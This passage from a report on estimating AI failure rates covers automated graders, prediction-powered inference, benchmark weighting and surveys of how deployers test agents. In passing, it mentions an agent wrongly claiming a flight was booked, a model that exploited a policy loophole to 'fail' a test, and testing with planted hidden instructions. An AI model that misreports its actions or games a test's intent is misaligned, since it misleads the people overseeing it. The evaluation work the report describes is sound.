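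If a clerk has already graded 2,050 randomly chosen contracts to test the automated grader, the firm could estimate the failure rate directly from those grades, with a margin of error of about 0.65 points. That is more precise than the corrected result, so the automated grader adds nothing. It would start to help if its false-alarm rate fell from 2% to about 1.5%.

Graders often fall short of this standard on harder material. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. With the correction, none gave more precise results than the human grades alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 such comparisons. But people often disagree about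 which answer is better, so a grader should do better at checking a due date.

### Combining a few human grades with many automated ones

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a tradeoff between a small set of human grades, which gives a noisy estimate of the failure rate, and a large set of automated grades, which gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It estimates the failure rate from the automated grades, then adjusts that estimate by the average gap between human and automated grades on the cases that have both.

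Suppose the automated grader flags 4.0% of 20,000 contracts. The grader and a clerk also each check another 1,000 contracts, chosen at random from the same period. The clerk finds 23 errors (2.3%). The grader flags 41 (4.1%), of which 21 are real errors and 20 are false alarms. The grader's rate on these contracts is 1.8 points too high, so the combined estimate is 4.0% − 1.8% = 2.2%.

This isn't any more precise than the clerk's own result, because the grader and the clerk disagree about as often as the model fails. A later version of the method, called PPI++, reduces the weight on the automated grades when they are unreliable. In this example, the best weight is about one half. The firm starts with the clerk's 2.3% and adds half of the difference between the grader's two rates:

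2.3% + 0.5 × (4.0% − 4.1%) = 2.25%

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| The clerk's 1,000 grades alone | ±0.93 points |
| Automated grades at full weight | ±0.95 points |
| Automated grades at half weight | ±0.70 points |
| A better grader with 0.2% false alarms, at full weight | ±0.44 points |

The clerk would have to grade about 1,770 contracts to reach ±0.70 points without the automated grader, so the grader saves about $1,500. The better grader would save almost $7,000. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites a growing number of papers that apply these methods to AI evaluation.

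Prediction-powered inference works only if the clerk's contracts are representative. Suppose the firm instead tests the grader on 100 outputs it knows are wrong and 100 it knows are right. The grader flags 92 of the 200, or 46%, when half are wrong, so its rate appears to be 4 points too low. Adding those 4 points to the grader's original 4% gives 8%, more than three times the true rate. The correction for false alarms and misses still gives 2.3% because it uses the two groups separately, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But it can also be wrong if the 100 known errors are unusually easy to spot, as errors that led to complaints might be.

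### What the developer's figures add

A firm that has tested a model on its own contracts can still use a published benchmark if it gives the benchmark less weight. Suppose the model makes 12 errors on 200 of the firm's contracts, and the developer reports 20 errors on 500 benchmark cases. If the firm believes each benchmark case is a tenth as informative as one of its own contracts, it can count the benchmark as 2 errors in 50 cases.

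In Bayesian statistics, an estimate of this kind starts from a prior, which represents what is known before the new data. A common choice when little is known is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which amounts to adding half a failure and half a success. (Williams and colleagues made the same adjustment to their rates so that a count of zero didn't become a rate of zero.) Adding the discounted benchmark and the firm's own results gives

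(0.5 + 2 + 12) / (1 + 50 + 200) = 14.5 / 251 = 5.8%

| Weight of each benchmark case | Errors and cases counted | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 in 200 | 6.2% |
| One tenth | 14 in 250 | 5.8% |
| One half | 22 in 450 | 5.0% |
| Full | 32 in 700 | 4.6% |

If the firm gives the benchmark one tenth weight, the estimate stays close to the firm's own 6%. The 95% range narrows only slightly, from 3.3–9.9% to 3.2–9.0%. The benchmark adds as much information as 50 extra contracts, which a clerk could have graded for $100.

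The weight of one tenth is a judgement that can't be calculated from the benchmark alone. A firm that has tested several models on its own contracts could choose a weight based on how far their published scores were from its results. Discounting a benchmark that is too easy reduces its effect on the estimate but doesn't remove it. That effect shrinks as the firm collects more data. If the firm found 120 errors in 2,000 of its own contracts, the discounted benchmark would move the estimate by less than 0.1 points.

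Before the firm has run any tests of its own, it can only estimate the failure rate from the benchmark. At one tenth weight, the benchmark gives an estimate of 4.9%, with a range from roughly 1% to 12%. The firm can use this to rule out a model that nobody should use, but not to decide how many contracts to check.

Disclosure is much more useful for other purposes. A firm with ten possible models can use published results to pick three to test, avoiding seven trials at $400 each. Developers' documents can also suggest failures that a random sample of past contracts would miss. For example, a firm that has never received a contract with hidden instructions could get the idea of planting some in its own trial from OpenAI's security tests. If Anthropic's documentation mentions filters for biology, the firm can test contracts with laboratories separately.

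Developers' figures matter most for rare and severe failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 200,000 contracts, the firm would need to process 600,000 contracts without a failure. That would take the firm two and a half years, while a developer may handle that many requests in a day.

### Repeating the test

The second test takes much less work than the first, because the firm now knows the correct terms for its 753 contracts. When a new model comes out, a program can compare its answers with those terms, and the clerk only has to check the ones that don't match. Anthropic reports that companies with such tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks.

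Testing both models on the same contracts also makes them easier to compare. Suppose the old model gets 15 of 750 contracts wrong and the new one gets 6 wrong. The intervals for their failure rates overlap (1.2% to 3.3% and 0.4% to 1.7%). But if 3 of the contracts they got wrong were the same, the old model alone failed on 12 and the new model alone failed on 3. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the new model is probably better.

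A more capable model is not always better in an existing system. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Some kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break instructions and tests built around the old model.

The firm should replace some of the 753 contracts regularly. Otherwise, staff will gradually adjust the instructions to suit those contracts, and the measured failure rate will fall faster than the real one.

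Many teams also keep a set of past failures, which is a good way to check that old problems haven't returned. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. But such a set can't give a failure rate, for the same reason that OpenAI's sets of difficult conversations can't.

Between full tests, the firm can have a clerk grade 50 random contracts a week for $100. At a failure rate of 2%, it would expect one error a week. Suppose it investigates whenever there are five or more:

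| True failure rate | Chance of five or more errors in a week's 50 |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.3% |
| 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 57% |

The firm would get a false alarm about once every six years. If a bad update raised the rate to 10%, the firm would probably notice within two weeks, but it would take about 20 weeks on average to notice a rise to 4%. The identity tests described earlier can detect some model changes before any errors show up, and the firm can then run its full test immediately.

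Some firms review only the outputs that software marks as doubtful. This catches errors efficiently, but it doesn't show how often the confident outputs are wrong. Pan and colleagues describe teams that deal with this by having experts review the doubtful outputs and also checking a random share of the confident ones. If doubtful outputs make up 10% of the work, and reviewers find errors in 12% of them and in 0.9% of the sampled confident outputs, the failure rate before review is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 0.9%, or about 2%.

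### When a random sample isn't enough

A random sample will probably miss an error as rare as the one that sends $50,000 to the wrong place twice a month. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from cases where a rare failure is likely, then correcting for the uneven sample. If all such errors occur in the 1% of contracts that list two bank accounts, a sample of 300 of those contracts has a 95% chance of including at least one error, compared with 3% for 300 drawn from all contracts. This works only if the firm already suspects that contracts with two accounts are prone to the error.

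Preventing the loss may be cheaper than measuring how often it occurs. To keep a $50,000 payment from going astray, the firm only needs to check payments of that size. If those come from 2% of its contracts, a clerk can check all of them for $800 a month. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues took similar precautions. Some let their agents read systems but not change them, and others required a person to approve important steps.

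Errors can build up over a long agent task. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps will fail on 18% of tasks if the steps are independent and any error ruins the task. In practice, agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, and one early misunderstanding can spoil every later step, so a deployer should test whole tasks as well as single steps. Testing whole tasks is expensive. If expert review costs $50 per task, a sample of 753 costs almost $38,000. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which limits the build-up of errors and makes each stage easier to test.

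The grader should check what the agent did, because its final message may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer their flight is booked, but the database may contain no reservation. A strict test can also fail an agent that did well. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected.

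Consistency also matters when customers use an agent repeatedly. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

A firm with no past contracts to sample could borrow documents from a trade association or write its own, but invented contracts are likely to be tidier than real ones. Public data can also help, as WildChat did in forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour, though with larger errors. The best option is usually to launch with a clerk checking every contract. Checking the first 5,000 would cost $10,000 and would give the failure rate to within 0.4 percentage points if it is near 2%. The checks would also prevent about $6,000 in losses, so the net cost of the estimate would be about $4,000.

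Confidential documents limit who can do the grading. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and some teams relied on contracts that stopped the model's developer from training on it. Using another developer's model as the grader would expose the documents to a second company. The firm could avoid this by using clerks who already handle these documents, or a model with public weights on its own computers. It could also remove suppliers' names before grading, but not the dates and discounts it wants to test.

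Cost is the main problem for small deployers. A firm with 200 contracts a month would need almost four months to collect 753. At a failure rate of 2%, errors would cost it $240 a month, while checking every contract would cost $400. Knowing the rate would therefore save it at most $160 a month, so the firm would need more than nine months to recover the test's $1,500 cost. Such a firm should probably grade a few dozen contracts to rule out a terrible model, then check the large payments. It would also gain the most from a developer's detailed error table, since it can't afford to make its own.

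### How many deployers test, and how

Most organisations that deploy AI agents do some testing, but often without a fixed set of cases. Pan and colleagues, who collected data between April and November 2025, interviewed 20 teams. Of these, 15 had no benchmark of their own and relied on users' feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Two teams said that collecting and labelling data had taken months. One, whose agent helps obtain approval from health insurers, learned of errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

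In the survey that accompanied the interviews, 74% of respondents said people checked the outputs, and 52% used a model to grade them. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 74% could easily be 15 points too high or too low. The researchers also recruited partly through their professional networks, and teams with working systems may have been more willing to take part.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, found that 52.4% of organisations tested agents on a set of cases before release and 37.3% evaluated them on live traffic. Among those with agents already in use, 22.8% did no evaluation at all. By contrast, 89% of all respondents' organisations had some way to trace what their agents did. They had the records they would need to measure a failure rate, but many hadn't graded them. (LangChain sells tools for both tracing and evaluation,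 and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so other industries may test less.)

Informal testing is common even among people who build AI products professionally. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, whose methods included "vibe checks", in which someone tries a few inputs and judges whether the answers seem right. A few hand-picked inputs are not enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one. The researchers defend these checks as a sensible response to unpredictable systems, and they probably are sensible for spotting an odd tone or a new kind of mistake.

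Some of the practitioners had collected good data and still didn't know what to fix, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model. A failure rate doesn't identify the source either. For example, the contracts firm would need to keep the text its scanner produced to learn whether the model misread a date or received the wrong one.

Large companies have similar gaps. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams (332 survey responses) in which only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort.

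More recent surveys suggest that companies have doubts about their own tests. In research by the news site VentureBeat, reproduced in Machine Learning Times, half of the organisations surveyed had, within a year, released an agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and then caused a failure for a customer. This suggests that knowing a system's failure rate is more useful than knowing that it passed. The tests may still have been sound, since a system with a 2% failure rate could deserve to pass and would still produce 400 errors in 20,000 cases.

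*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 56% let them make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may partly reflect who answered each survey, but either figure means that many companies depend on automated graders and need to know those graders' error rates.

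There is little evidence on how much monitoring helps after launch. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry publications, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI claimed real-world use without evaluating it. One vendor, for example, cited its 4,000 customer teams, which doesn't show that its product catches errors. The review found much more evidence on whether tools detect technical problems than on whether they improve business results.

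American hospitals test their AI models more than most deployers do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models in 2024, and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after launch. The share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test.

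Those figures cover tools such as sepsis alerts, which a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient. By 2025, 77% of American hospitals used generative AI, most commonly to write notes from recordings of appointments (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). If a note leaves out an allergy, later events won't reveal the omission unless the patient has a reaction, so somebody has to compare a sample of the notes with the recordings.
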